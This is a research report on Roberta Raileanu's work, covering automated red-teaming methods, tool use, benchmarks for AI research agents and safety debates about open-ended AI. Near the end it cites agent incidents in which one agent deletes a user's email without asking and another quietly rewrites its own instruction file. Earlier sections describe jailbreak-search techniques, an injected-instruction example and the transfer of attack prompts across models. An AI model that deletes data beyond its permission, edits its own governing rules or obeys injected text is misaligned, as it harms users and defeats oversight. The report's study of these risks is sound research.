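*PersonaTeaming* (2025) broadens the search by varying who appears to be asking. The model that rewrites prompts adopts the persona of an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user, and the system can also generate new personas as it runs. Personas add variation that a list of styles may miss, since a nurse and a teenager might ask about the same drug for different reasons and in different words.

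*AgenticRed* (2026) applies evolution to the red-teaming method itself. Its archive stores whole attack systems and their benchmark scores. A language model reads the archive and writes the program for a new system, which runs on the same benchmark. The process produces several new systems per generation and keeps only the best. This could discover attack methods that nobody had listed. But because it selects for success alone, it may discard a weak system that would have led to a better one. Rainbow Teaming tries to preserve such stepping stones.

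### Conversations, code and agents

In its main experiments, Rainbow Teaming judged a model's response to a single message. A real attacker can reply to a refusal, and a model working as an agent also reads and acts on material from strangers.

*RedTWIZ* (2025) builds directly on Rainbow Teaming, which it cites along with *Ferret*, and extends the grid to conversations with models that write software. The grid has ten categories of malicious request and ten attack styles, and each of its 100 cells holds a set of prompts instead of one. The starting prompts come from the Amazon Nova AI Challenge. Each conversation gets a score from 0 to 1, based mainly on whether the target writes malicious code.

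*FERRET* (2026), a separate work from *Ferret*, describes a method that learns new prompts and develops them into conversations. Earlier, FLIRT learned new prompts but did not develop them into conversations, and GOAT conducted conversations but needed someone to supply the goal. FERRET uses four text-based attack strategies and three that involve images. The paper's main experiment compares FERRET's conversations with FLIRT's single messages, which tests whether a conversation helps but doesn't show which method writes better opening prompts.

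OpenAI's method is the most relevant of these for agents because Beutel and colleagues also used it for indirect prompt injection, where the hidden instructions may be in a tool's output. They say it is the first published method to automate red-teaming for such attacks.

Rainbow Teaming would need a different Judge to find prompt injections, because a successful injection may produce a response that looks harmless. For example, an assistant might suddenly recommend daily exercise because a stranger's injected text told it to. The advice isn't dangerous, but the assistant has obeyed the stranger instead of its user, and the same weakness could let the stranger make it do something worse. A separate test for each injection goal can detect this, while a general safety classifier would miss it.

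### What do laboratories use?

Meta reportedly used Rainbow Teaming for Llama 3, and Beutel and colleagues built an attacker at OpenAI. This is evidence of interest at two large laboratories, but work from 2024 can't establish how anyone tests models released in 2026. A laboratory may also publish a method without using it in its release process.

Better evidence would come from system cards, in which laboratories describe the safety tests of a new model, or from evaluations published by government institutes. Either source would have to name Rainbow Teaming or describe a search that keeps the best attack of each kind. A general mention of automated red-teaming would not be enough, because the term also covers PAIR, trained attackers and simple lists of generated questions.

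## Can AI agents do research, and what does she think they still lack?

A research agent is a language model that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and revises in a loop. Such agents can often improve a machine-learning system when they can use a score to check whether a change helped, although they still fail a lot. They do worse when they have to decide what is worth trying. Raileanu's 2026 talks are about that gap, and her work on it started with teaching language models to use other software.

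### Toolformer: learning when to ask for help

Language models of the early 2020s wrote fluent prose but made mistakes in basic arithmetic. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu, Raileanu and five colleagues trained a model to call five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. In one example, the model is writing about a test that 400 of 1,400 participants passed. It sends 400/1400 to the calculator, gets back 0.29 and continues with "29%".

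Earlier methods needed many human annotations or worked only for one kind of task. Toolformer needs a handful of written examples per tool, and the model produces the rest of its training data:

1. The model reads ordinary text and proposes places where a tool might help, along with what to send to it.
2. Software runs each proposed call and records the result.
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the following text easier to predict.
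4. The model trains on the same text with the surviving calls inserted.

The filter measures the model's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually come next. Only the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) count, and the nearest count most. A call survives if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ

*L*⁺ is the loss when the model sees both the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of the loss with neither and the loss with the call but no result. Using the lower loss prevents a call from being kept just because its question contains a hint. If *L*⁻ is 2.4 and *L*⁺ is 1.1, the difference is 1.3, and the call passes a threshold τ of 1. To pass that threshold, a result has to make the next few tokens about 2.7 times as probable on a weighted average. For the calculator, a rarely used tool, raising τ from 0.5 to 2 cut the number of examples from 3,680 to 138.

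Schick and colleagues applied this to GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and tested how well it filled in the missing fact in three sets of statements. With tools, it beat the best version without them by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points, and it also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. Further training on the same text without tool calls made little difference, so the gain came from the tools.

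The model called the question-answering system for 98.1% of these statements. That system was a language model trained on factual questions, so the result reflects the model's choice of when to call a tool more than its own factual recall. The researchers also increased the number of calls by starting one whenever the token for a call was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. The model could make only one call per text, so it could not look up a number and then calculate with it.

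The filter keeps whatever helps to predict the text, so if the text is wrong, a wrong result may help more than a right one. Its great advantage is that it needs no human judge, and much of Raileanu's later argument depends on where such automatic signals exist.

### Tools in Llama 3

Toolformer was a research prototype, but Raileanu's tool-use team at Meta put the idea into a widely used model, Llama 3. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers trained the model to use several tools, including the Brave search engine for questions about recent events. They relied on human annotators instead of Toolformer's filter. The model could make several tool calls in a row and use a new tool after reading a description of it.

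The same paper reports a coding result that bears on research agents. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own coding answers did not help, and sometimes made it worse. Meta's developers then ran the generated code through automatic checks and tests, sent any errors back to the model for correction, and trained only on the solutions that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The model could learn from its own work once it had these external test results, which Meta calls a "source of truth".

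### MLGym: improving on a baseline

Research agents combine these skills. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), including Raileanu, studied how such agents should search for solutions. Raileanu was also the last-listed author of *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an environment for training and testing agents on 13 research tasks. According to *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which uses the same tasks, they include predicting house prices, classifying and captioning images, training a language model, playing simple video games, and writing strategies for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

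An agent in MLGym gets a task, a working baseline solution and a computer where it can run commands and edit files. It typically reads the code, changes something, trains a model, checks the score and repeats until it submits. MLGym keeps the agent separate from the environment, as reinforcement-learning software usually does, so researchers can use MLGym to train agents as well as test them.

Each task has its own measure, such as accuracy for images or reward for a video game, so the scores can't simply be averaged. Nathani and colleagues instead measure how close each agent came to the best agent's score on every task. They plot the share of tasks on which it came within 10%, within 20% and so on, and use the area under that curve as the agent's overall score. According to the project page, *The MLGym Framework*, each agent had four tries per task. OpenAI's o1-preview came first, while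 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 99% of o1-preview's score at about a ninth of the cost.

The 99% figure only compares the model with o1-preview and doesn't measure how good either is at research. The agents usually beat the baseline, but mostly by finding better hyperparameters, which are settings such as how fast a network learns. None produced a new hypothesis, a new algorithm or a substantial improvement. The project page describes six levels of research ability and places MLGym's tasks mainly at Level 1, near the bottom.

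Those models are long out of date. The design of the test may also have encouraged incremental solutions, since an agent that starts with complete working code can easily improve its score a little by adjusting it.

### AIRS-Bench: starting from nothing

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents no baseline. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers, and each has a published best result to compare against. The team built about 100 tasks, then selected these 20 for accuracy and manageable cost. Raileanu is one of the paper's 37 authors, and it appeared nine months after she left Meta.

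Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. One task is to answer mathematical word problems, and the measure is the share of correct answers. The agent has to write code that builds and runs a model, and the score is based on that model's answers, not the agent's own. The agent has 24 hours and one powerful graphics processor. It may start from existing models, although those stored locally date from 2021 or earlier. It can't see the test answers or the published method.

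The scoring gives more credit for progress near the top, where progress is usually hardest. For a result *s* and a perfect result *s*\*, Lupidi and colleagues calculate

φ(*s*) = −log₁₀ |*s* − *s*\*|

and then rescale φ so that the worst valid result on a task scores 0 and the published best scores 1. Suppose the worst accuracy is 50%, the published best is 95% and an agent reaches 90%. The values of φ are 0.30, 1.30 and 1.00, so the agent scores 0.70. On an ordinary linear scale it would score 0.89. The logarithm treats halving the remaining errors as equally valuable wherever it happens, and the agent still makes twice as many errors as the published method.

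The researchers tested 14 agents, each combining one of six language models with a scaffold, the program that controls when the model runs and how its output is used. Some agents made a single attempt, and others repeatedly revised one solution. A third group used AIRA-dojo, the search software from Toledo and colleagues' project, which drafts several solutions, repairs those that crash and keeps improving the best one.

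The average score was 0.241, counting every run that produced nothing usable as zero. Lupidi and colleagues put the share of valid submissions at 55.1% in one place and 59.3% in another. With either figure, the valid runs must have averaged a little over 0.4, so the low overall score reflects unreliability as well as weak solutions.

The search software helped most agents that used it. With it, a 20-billion-parameter model did about as well as one with 120 billion. An agent's score therefore reflects its scaffold as much as its model. The six models tested, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were already behind the strongest available when the paper appeared.

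On 16 of the 20 tasks, no run matched the published best. On the other four, at least one did better:

| Task | Published best | Best agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | 0.905 | 0.931 | Trained two existing models and a third to combine their outputs |
| How similar are two sentences? (correlation) | 0.85 | 0.89 | Took a weighted average of three existing models |
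| What does a pronoun refer to? (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.88 | Trained one existing model in the standard way |
| Forecasting ride-share data (error, lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | Trained a small network on the data |

These are real improvements, but none required a new idea. Combining several models is a standard way to gain a few points. The published result on pronouns dates from 2020, and the published forecasting model was a general one, not trained on the ride-share data. Each task had at least 140 runs (14 agents with at least ten each), and the table shows the best of them. Agents exceeded the published result in 1.58% of all agent-task combinations.

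### Why DiscoGen hides the test

MLGym and AIRS-Bench share a weakness. They test an agent's method only on held-out examples from the dataset used to develop it. This measures whether the trained model copes with new examples, but not whether the method works on other datasets, which is usually the point of inventing an algorithm.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues built DiscoGen to separate the two (*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, 2026). Suppose an agent has to invent a loss function, the formula that measures a network's error, for classifying images. It may experiment on two collections of images, but its score comes from training a classifier with its formula on a third collection it has never seen. DiscoGen creates the code for the hidden test only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot find that code while it works. It also restores any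 file the agent was not supposed to change.

Alexander Goldie at the University of Oxford led the project, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper. Raileanu, listed under her UCL affiliation, was one of three equal supervisors, with Shimon Whiteson and Jakob Foerster. Air Street Press' account of her London talk credits the work to "her team", which gives her a larger role than the paper does.

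DiscoGen is a generator, like the programs that build new levels for the games in Raileanu's earlier research. It divides an algorithm into modules, such as the loss function, the network and the optimiser (the rule for updating the network), and asks the agent to write some of them while the rest stay fixed. For a field with *m* modules, *d* datasets and *b* backends (versions of the underlying code), the number of possible tasks is

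*N* = 2 × 3 × *b* × (2^*m* − 1) × (3^*d* − 2^(*d*+1) + 1)

The 2 stands for two starting points, an empty file or a working baseline. The 3 stands for three aims: the best result, the least energy or the least time. With three modules, four datasets and one backend, the other factors work out as follows:

- Each module is either open to the agent or fixed, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. One of them leaves the agent nothing to write, so 7 remain.
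- Each dataset is for practice, for the hidden test or unused, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Of these, 16 have no practice data and 16 have no test data. The combination with neither is in both groups, so 81 − 16 − 16 + 1 = 50 remain.

One of DiscoGen's 14 fields, the design of training levels for game-playing agents, has 2 × 3 × 1 × 7 × 50 = 2,100 tasks. This field is the subject of MAESTRO.

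The paper counts about 99.3 billion tasks across all 14 fields. The abstract on the project page, *DiscoGen*, says "millions", although a table on the same page adds up to 99.3 billion. Air Street Press reported "more than 400 million" from Raileanu's talk, under the name DiscoBench. The totals probably differ because the generator grew between versions, as one extra dataset almost triples the count for a field.

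The total means little in any case, because about 98% of the tasks belong to a single field, multi-agent reinforcement learning. That field has so many tasks because it has 17 datasets to divide up, and many of the tasks differ only in which datasets are for practice and which are for the test. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing a field first and then a task within it, so that this field doesn't crowd out the others. The median field has about 60,000 tasks, still far more than the 13 in MLGym or the 20 in AIRS-Bench.

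### DiscoBench: agents against the textbook

DiscoBench is a fixed subset of DiscoGen tasks for comparing agents. For each field, it has one task for each module, where the agent writes only that module, and one task where the agent writes all the modules. Goldie and colleagues tested three freely available language models using the agent software from MLGym. The agents started from empty files.

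They compared the results with a baseline that uses standard algorithms. The table uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| | Valid solutions, one module | Valid solutions, all modules | Elo on practice datasets | Elo on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | – | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 1031 | 998 |
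| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 892 | 931 |

The standard algorithms beat every agent. An agent could have matched them by implementing the textbook method, and many of those methods were not even the best choice for the data. The agents often failed to produce any code that ran. Some failures were syntax errors, and others came from code that assumed all data would have the same shape as the practice data.

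DeepSeek-V3.2's results show why the hidden test is useful. The model trailed the standard algorithms by 98 points on the datasets it could practise on and by 146 on the hidden ones, so its methods carried over less well than the standard ones. Goldie and colleagues see signs of overfitting in the results as a whole, but GPT-OSS was closer to the standard algorithms on the hidden datasets than on the practice ones.

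Cost limited the researchers to open models, so these results don't show what the strongest commercial models could do, but they do show how quickly the difficulty rises. In a separate experiment on the project page, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced valid reinforcement-learning code 75% of the time when it had to write one module, 47% with two, 8% with three and never with four.

### Does practice on more tasks help?

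A generator with so many tasks makes it possible to train agents to discover algorithms in general. Goldie and colleagues tried a low-compute version of this, leaving the agent's language model unchanged and improving its prompt, the written instructions it follows. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the agent's results and rewrote the prompt 30 times. In one condition it worked with the same task every time, and in others it worked with 5, 10 or 30 different tasks.

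| Different tasks seen | Elo on hidden datasets, familiar fields | Elo on hidden datasets, new fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1067 | 1024 |

Agents did better with prompts that came from more varied practice. Prompts from a single task were full of advice about that task, while those from 30 tasks gave broader guidance on doing research. The improvement was clear in familiar fields, where a gap of 102 points means the agent with the 30-task prompt would win about 64% of comparisons. In fields the prompt-writing model had never seen, the gap was 41 points, or about 56% of comparisons, and the margins of error overlap. The ratings rise at every step in both columns, so the effect in new fields may well be real, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

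This pattern did not appear on the practice datasets. In familiar fields, the prompts from five tasks scored highest on those datasets, so they would have ranked first on a benchmark without hidden datasets. Raileanu's game experiments had similarly suggested that scores on training levels can be misleading.

### Her recipe for discovery

Raileanu gave her view of all this in two talks in 2026, the London talk in June and an invited talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, the abstract for the ICML talk, she writes that current systems are good at hill climbing (improving a score step by step) and at combining existing ideas, but struggle to find their own research problems or make the conceptual leaps that groundbreaking discoveries need. She proposes a three-part remedy.

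The first is reinforcement learning, for problems where progress can be measured. An agent rewarded for results can find solutions no person would try. Her example is move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but helped AlphaGo win the game. Unlike Go, most scientific questions don't come with a score, so someone has to decide what would count as progress. Raileanu considers that decision a large part of the research.

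The second part is open-ended search, for problems where progress can't be measured in advance. The search keeps a population of ideas, varies them, and selects for novelty, diversity and interest as well as performance. She uses Rainbow Teaming as an example of how this can work, and suggests that the same method could carry ideas from one scientific field to another.

The third is meta-learning, which means getting better at discovery by practising on many different problems. DeepMind set the precedent by training agents on huge numbers of games, and DiscoGen is an attempt to provide the same variety for research.

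She hopes scientists and language models will together make discoveries that neither would make alone, because scientists know one field deeply and the models are trained on text from all fields. She does not expect machines to replace scientists under this plan.

All three parts need some way to tell a good result from a bad one, and Raileanu thinks this is missing. "The key is, do you have the right signal?" she asked in London. Researchers know how to search for almost anything they can score, but nobody can reliably score novelty, taste or a failed idea that will turn out to be useful in ten years.

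Her stopgap is to let a language model judge what a person would find interesting. *MLRC-Bench* provides some evidence against relying on this. It tested agents on seven research competitions and found that ideas a language model rated as innovative did not reliably perform well. The best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entrants.

This leaves the judge's ratings without an obvious check, though it doesn't refute her proposal, because a stepping stone doesn't have to work immediately. Samvelyan and colleagues could catch reward hacking by comparing evaluators and reading the prompts, but ratings of scientific interest might be wrong for years before anyone could tell.

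Rainbow Teaming also had a fixed list of categories to fill, and no one can write such a list for discoveries that haven't been made. DiscoGen doesn't fill this gap either, because all its tasks have a score. Practice on those tasks may make agents better at the first kind of problem in her recipe without helping with the second.

### Do agents really plateau?

Raileanu's main factual claim is that agents improve quickly at first and then level off, while human experts given more time keep getting better. Testing this properly takes long runs, because experts often need time too, and a comparison that stops after a few hours could easily miss their advantage. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at difficult machine-learning engineering problems. Most attempts made some progress, but only 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution.

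*ResearchGym* reports uneven performance rather than a plateau. An agent built on GPT-5 beat the existing baseline in only 1 of 15 evaluations and completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks. It was often impatient, managed its time poorly and was overconfident in weak hypotheses. Yet in one run it outperformed the solution from a paper that ICML highlighted in 2025. Newer agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between what they could do occasionally and what they did reliably. If an agent can beat such a solution once, it is limited at least partly by its consistency, which more attempts or better scaffolds might improve.

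The closest test of open-ended research is a July 2026 study by a Princeton-led team, who describe it in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions, then set agents to work on them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing. In the full paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves.

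The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found failures that look much like the plateau in Raileanu's talk. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

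The logs fit her explanation less well. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the expert reviewers, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the whole problem. The agents abandoned those directions after testing them on poor or artificial data, which is a failure to get a good signal, as she would predict. But they also had a fairly good signal from their own automated reviews, which raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of doing better experiments. A better measure of quality would not help much if the agent didn't act on it. Training an agent against such a measure might teach it to do so, but no one has shown this for open-ended research.

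Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team acknowledges these problems, and also that two of its leaders are publicly known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI. They recruited co-authors who don't all share that position, and who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first idea. The scaffold may also have caused some of the failures, as it did in AIRS-Bench. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got similar results, so the problem was not limited to Claude.

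Models released since July may do better, but success where results are easy to check, such as a faster program or a software-verified proof, would be weak evidence against her claim. She already accepts that agents can make rapid progress on such problems, and AI as Normal Technology agrees, pointing out that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems faster and cheaper. Stronger evidence against a plateau would be an agent that chose its own question, abandoned its first approach when the results were poor, and produced a paper that independent experts wanted to build on.

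Her larger goal is for machines to make discoveries faster than people can, but the slow parts of research limit the overall speed. If agents did half of the work a hundred times faster and people did the other half at the usual speed, the whole project would go only about twice as fast.

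## What has she said about safety, and what risks do others see in open-ended systems?

Raileanu has said little about AI safety in her own name. Her fullest safety argument is in the Rainbow Teaming paper, which she wrote with eleven other people. Her 2026 talks were about scientific discovery. Other researchers, including some of her co-authors, have led the debate about whether open-ended systems are safe, but their views are not evidence of hers.

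### Her own words

In the abstract of her ICML talk, her most recent published statement, Raileanu describes a possible path to superhuman scientific discovery and does not mention safety or risk. In her curriculum vitae, she lists five research interests: open-endedness, AI for scientific discovery, creativity, self-improvement and language-model agents.

An old copy of her home page, from her time at Meta, describes her team's aim as accelerating AI research and development with agents. This comes closest to a remark about the pace of AI, but it describes one team's work and doesn't show whether she thinks the whole field should move faster.

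Her CV also shows some involvement in safety questions. She helped organise a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS in 2023 and one on self-improving foundation models at ICLR in 2025. She spoke at an Oxford workshop on robust language models in July 2024 and at a summit on evaluating the reliability of agents in May 2025. The CV gives only the titles of these events, and workshop organisers often invite people who disagree with them, so the list shows which topics interested her but not what she concluded about them.

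None of these documents contains a statement on catastrophic risk, regulation, the release of model weights, the dangers of self-improving AI or how fast AI should advance. No interview or post on X was found in which she takes a position on these questions. She may have discussed them somewhere less visible, and a short abstract leaves out most of a talk, so the lack of a known statement is not evidence for or against any view.

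### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter on a subject close to her work. It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

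The letter, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, begins with the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories warn of a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want an option to gain time, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

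Raileanu is not among the 867 people named in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of an open letter's list of signatories saved on 28 July. Her opinion can't be inferred from this. She could be one of the 267 people who had signed anonymously by then, or one of those who signed later. People also decline to sign for reasons unrelated to a letter's content, such as an employer's rules or a dislike of open letters.

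Several people who have written about open-endedness did sign, among them Edward Hughes, Tom Schaul and Adrien Ecoffet.

### Text she co-signed

The Rainbow Teaming paper doesn't show who wrote which passage. As a co-author, Raileanu has some responsibility for its argument, but the wording may be someone else's.

Samvelyan and colleagues want varied attacks both to diagnose a model's weaknesses and to train it to resist attack, and one archive of prompts can serve both purposes. They present these prompts as a complement to those that paid workers write. They also hope that alternating between search and training could let language models keep improving "with minimal human intervention". This is the paper's clearest statement on self-improvement, and it concerns only a model's resistance to attack.

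They also had to consider misuse, since a program that finds ways past a model's refusals could help the people those refusals are meant to stop. They address this in one paragraph of an appendix, arguing that two of the method's limitations make malicious use less likely. Rainbow Teaming needs much more computing power than simpler attacks such as PAIR, and its undirected search is less likely to produce a prompt for one specific purpose, such as a fake news article about a particular public figure. The team also withheld the prompts that instruct the Mutator, the model that rewrites attacks, although the paper includes those for the Judge and the evaluators.

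Raileanu had commented on safety once before, as first author of a 2020 paper on RIDE with Rocktäschel. They noted that an agent rewarded for changing its surroundings might change them for the worse, and left the solution to future work.

### Does the misuse argument hold up?

Part of it is sound, because a criminal usually needs only one prompt that works, while a developer has to worry about all of them. Filling a hundred cells with different attacks is therefore much more useful to the developer, who is also more likely to be able to afford it. Someone who wants help with a single crime would do better with a cheaper method or a prompt already circulating online.

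The argument from cost is weaker, because once the prompts are public, only the first user has to run the search. In the team's own transfer tests, prompts developed against Llama 3 succeeded against GPT-4o 66% of the time, with up to four tries each. Anyone who obtained such an archive of 100 prompts could expect about 66 to work on GPT-4o, using at most 400 messages, though many of those successes would be mild, like the ode to pickpocketing.

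The paper's descriptions of the method's expense are also in some tension. In the section on training, Samvelyan and colleagues call it a "low-cost alternative" to human annotation, while in the appendix they give its heavy use of computing power as a reason not to worry. Both can be true, because the first comparison is with paid workers and the second is with PAIR. But a well-funded attacker could also afford a method cheap enough to replace a team of annotators.

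The claim that the method is poorly targeted fits the main experiment, where a prompt could concern any crime within a broad category. It fits the JailbreakBench experiment less well. There the team built the grid from specific behaviours instead of broad categories and compared the results with PAIR's. Neither method did well on this targeted task, but the grid method did better than PAIR.

The method's aim therefore depends on how someone sets up the grid. An attacker with a single purpose could use one behaviour and ten attack styles, which makes ten cells instead of 100. With the same number of attempts per cell, this would take about a tenth of the computing power. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test such a grid, so that estimate is only arithmetic, but the smaller grid would reduce both of the obstacles they rely on. Dang and colleagues later reported an average success rate of 81%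 on specified behaviours with a modified version of the method.

Withholding the Mutator's prompts probably slowed imitators a little. Toh and colleagues could not reproduce the original success rate on Llama 2, though they attributed this mainly to their smaller Mutator. Several groups still built working versions within about a year, because the paper describes every step and anyone who can write instructions for a language model can replace the missing prompts.

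This supports a modest version of the claim, that Rainbow Teaming is inconvenient for a casual attacker. It is less reassuring about a capable one. Samvelyan and colleagues make a comparative claim ("less likely") and offer no evidence about who uses such tools. A stronger defence of publishing would be that the method helps developers more than attackers, but that depends on whether developers run it and train on the results. Even that training helps only partly when a model's weights are already public, because the developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one.

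### What others reported from her talks

The main account of her June 2026 talk in London is a summary by the event's organiser, with a few direct quotations. According to Air Street Press, Raileanu presented Rainbow Teaming as a working example of open-ended search and suggested that the same approach should also work for scientific ideas and methods.

The 2024 paper presents the method as a safety tool, while the talk describes it as a step towards automated discovery. This is at most a change of emphasis, because the paper already described the method as versatile and used it to find trivia questions.

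The summary does not mention a difficulty with the analogy. Rainbow Teaming searches for the most harmful replies so that people can use them to prevent harm. A search for scientific ideas would select for novelty and interest, and a new way to make a toxin could score highly on both. Someone would have to add a separate test for harm, and the search might exploit that test's mistakes, as Rainbow Teaming's search did when Llama Guard's scores guided it.

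A profile that Air Street Press published before the event comes closer to discussing safety. It says an agent with tools can use them "badly, repeatedly, and confidently", and cites new adversarial pressures as one reason to want systems that keep learning. Those are the organiser's words, and the profile does not attribute them to her.

### What makes a system open-ended?

In the wider dispute, open-endedness has a stricter definition than in everyday use, which comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Raileanu did not co-write that paper, but two of its eight authors, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel, also worked on Rainbow Teaming.

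Under this definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, write the two conditions in terms of prediction errors. The system's products are *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on. *M*ₜ is what the observer knows after seeing the first *t* products, and *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ᵤ) is the observer's average error in predicting product *u* from that knowledge. The conditions use three times, *t* < *u* < *v*.

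- Novelty: for any *t* and *u*, there is some later *v* with *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ᵤ) < *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ᵥ). An observer who stops learning at time *t* will always meet something harder to predict later on.
- Learnability: *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ᵥ) > *L*(*M*ᵤ, *A*ᵥ). An observer who has seen more predicts better.

Someone who has read ten papers by an automated scientist might predict the 20th with an error of 2 and the 40th with an error of 3, which would mean the work is becoming less predictable. If reading 20 papers instead of ten lowered the error for the 40th to 2.5, there would also be something to learn from the work. Static on an untuned television doesn't meet the definition because studying it doesn't help anyone predict the rest.

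Rainbow Teaming would probably also stop counting as open-ended if it ran for long enough, because once its hundred cells hold strong attacks, the search would find little that is surprising. The warnings about open-ended systems therefore apply less to that method than to agents that would choose their own problems, which Raileanu hopes to build.

### Why its supporters want it

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended, and that the ingredients are now available. The definition helps explain why, since a machine would not be superhuman at discovery if people could always have predicted what it found, and its discoveries would be of little use if nobody could learn from them.

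Hughes made a similar case in a 2025 talk. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he predicted that AI systems would begin to define problems as well as solve them. In the abstract of his ICLR keynote, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, Rocktäschel lists automated red-teaming, Rainbow Teaming's field, among the self-improvement loops that already produce practical results.

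Hughes and colleagues end their paper on open-endedness with its safety implications, and they expect the subject to become increasingly "safety-critical". Their concerns include discoveries that can be used for good or harm, systems that act on their own, and goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that behaved well in training pursues a different goal in new situations.

### Can anyone predict what such a system will do?

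Researchers in the field raised the problem first. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether the creativity of an open-ended search can be "productively and predictably controlled". Their examples of what such a search might design range from new network architectures and learning algorithms to artificial general intelligence. Control is difficult because people use open-ended search to find things they could not have specified, so any restriction that makes the results more predictable may also remove some of the results they wanted.

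Sheth and colleagues try to make the argument formal. They define the estimated risk of a future product as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at time *t*:

*R*ₜ(*A*ᵤ) = the expected harm of *A*ᵤ, given *M*ₜ

A product counts as acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than some threshold ε. Safety certification fails if one product passes and a later one doesn't:

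*R*ₜ(*A*ᵤ) ≤ ε and *R*ₜ(*A*ᵥ) > ε

The general point is reasonable, since a test of today's products may not cover next year's, but the formula doesn't quite capture it. Both risks use the observer's knowledge at the same time *t*, so an observer who worked them out would already know that the later product was too dangerous. The formula leaves out the more worrying case, in which the observer underestimates the harm, so the estimated risk stays below ε but the actual harm turns out to be high.

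Their inference from novelty to danger also needs more support. Novelty means that an observer can't predict exactly what comes next, but people can often still predict its important properties. For example, nobody can predict which melodies a composing program will write, but we can be confident that none will be a weapon. We can't be as confident about an automated biologist, and Sheth and colleagues give the example of discoveries that could enable dangerous biological agents. The risk depends on what the system can produce and do, as well as on how surprising it is.

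The learnability condition is somewhat reassuring, because it means an observer who keeps watching an open-ended system gets better at predicting it. Sheth and colleagues accept something like this when they conclude that open-ended systems need continually updated guidance. But the definition does not guarantee that the observer will improve fast enough to catch a dangerous product before someone uses it.

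### Alignment without a fixed goal

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-endedness also changes the problem of alignment, which is making a system pursue what people want. The usual worry is that a developer specifies the wrong goal, or that a system learns a different goal from the one it was trained on. An open-ended system may have no stated goal to check. What it favours emerges from the whole process, including what the search keeps and discards.

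Their analogy is biological evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, though humans don't generally value that for its own sake. They like sugar, for example, because a taste for it once helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, a process that selects for novelty might produce agents with drives that nobody chose. Agents that behave well separately might also cause harm together. And because small early changes can have large later effects, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a bad outcome happened.

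Much of this argument is theoretical, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. They support it with incidents involving OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf:

- One agent began deleting a user's email after its software compressed its memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. The user could not stop it remotely.
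- Another reportedly scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. People noticed the change only two weeks later.

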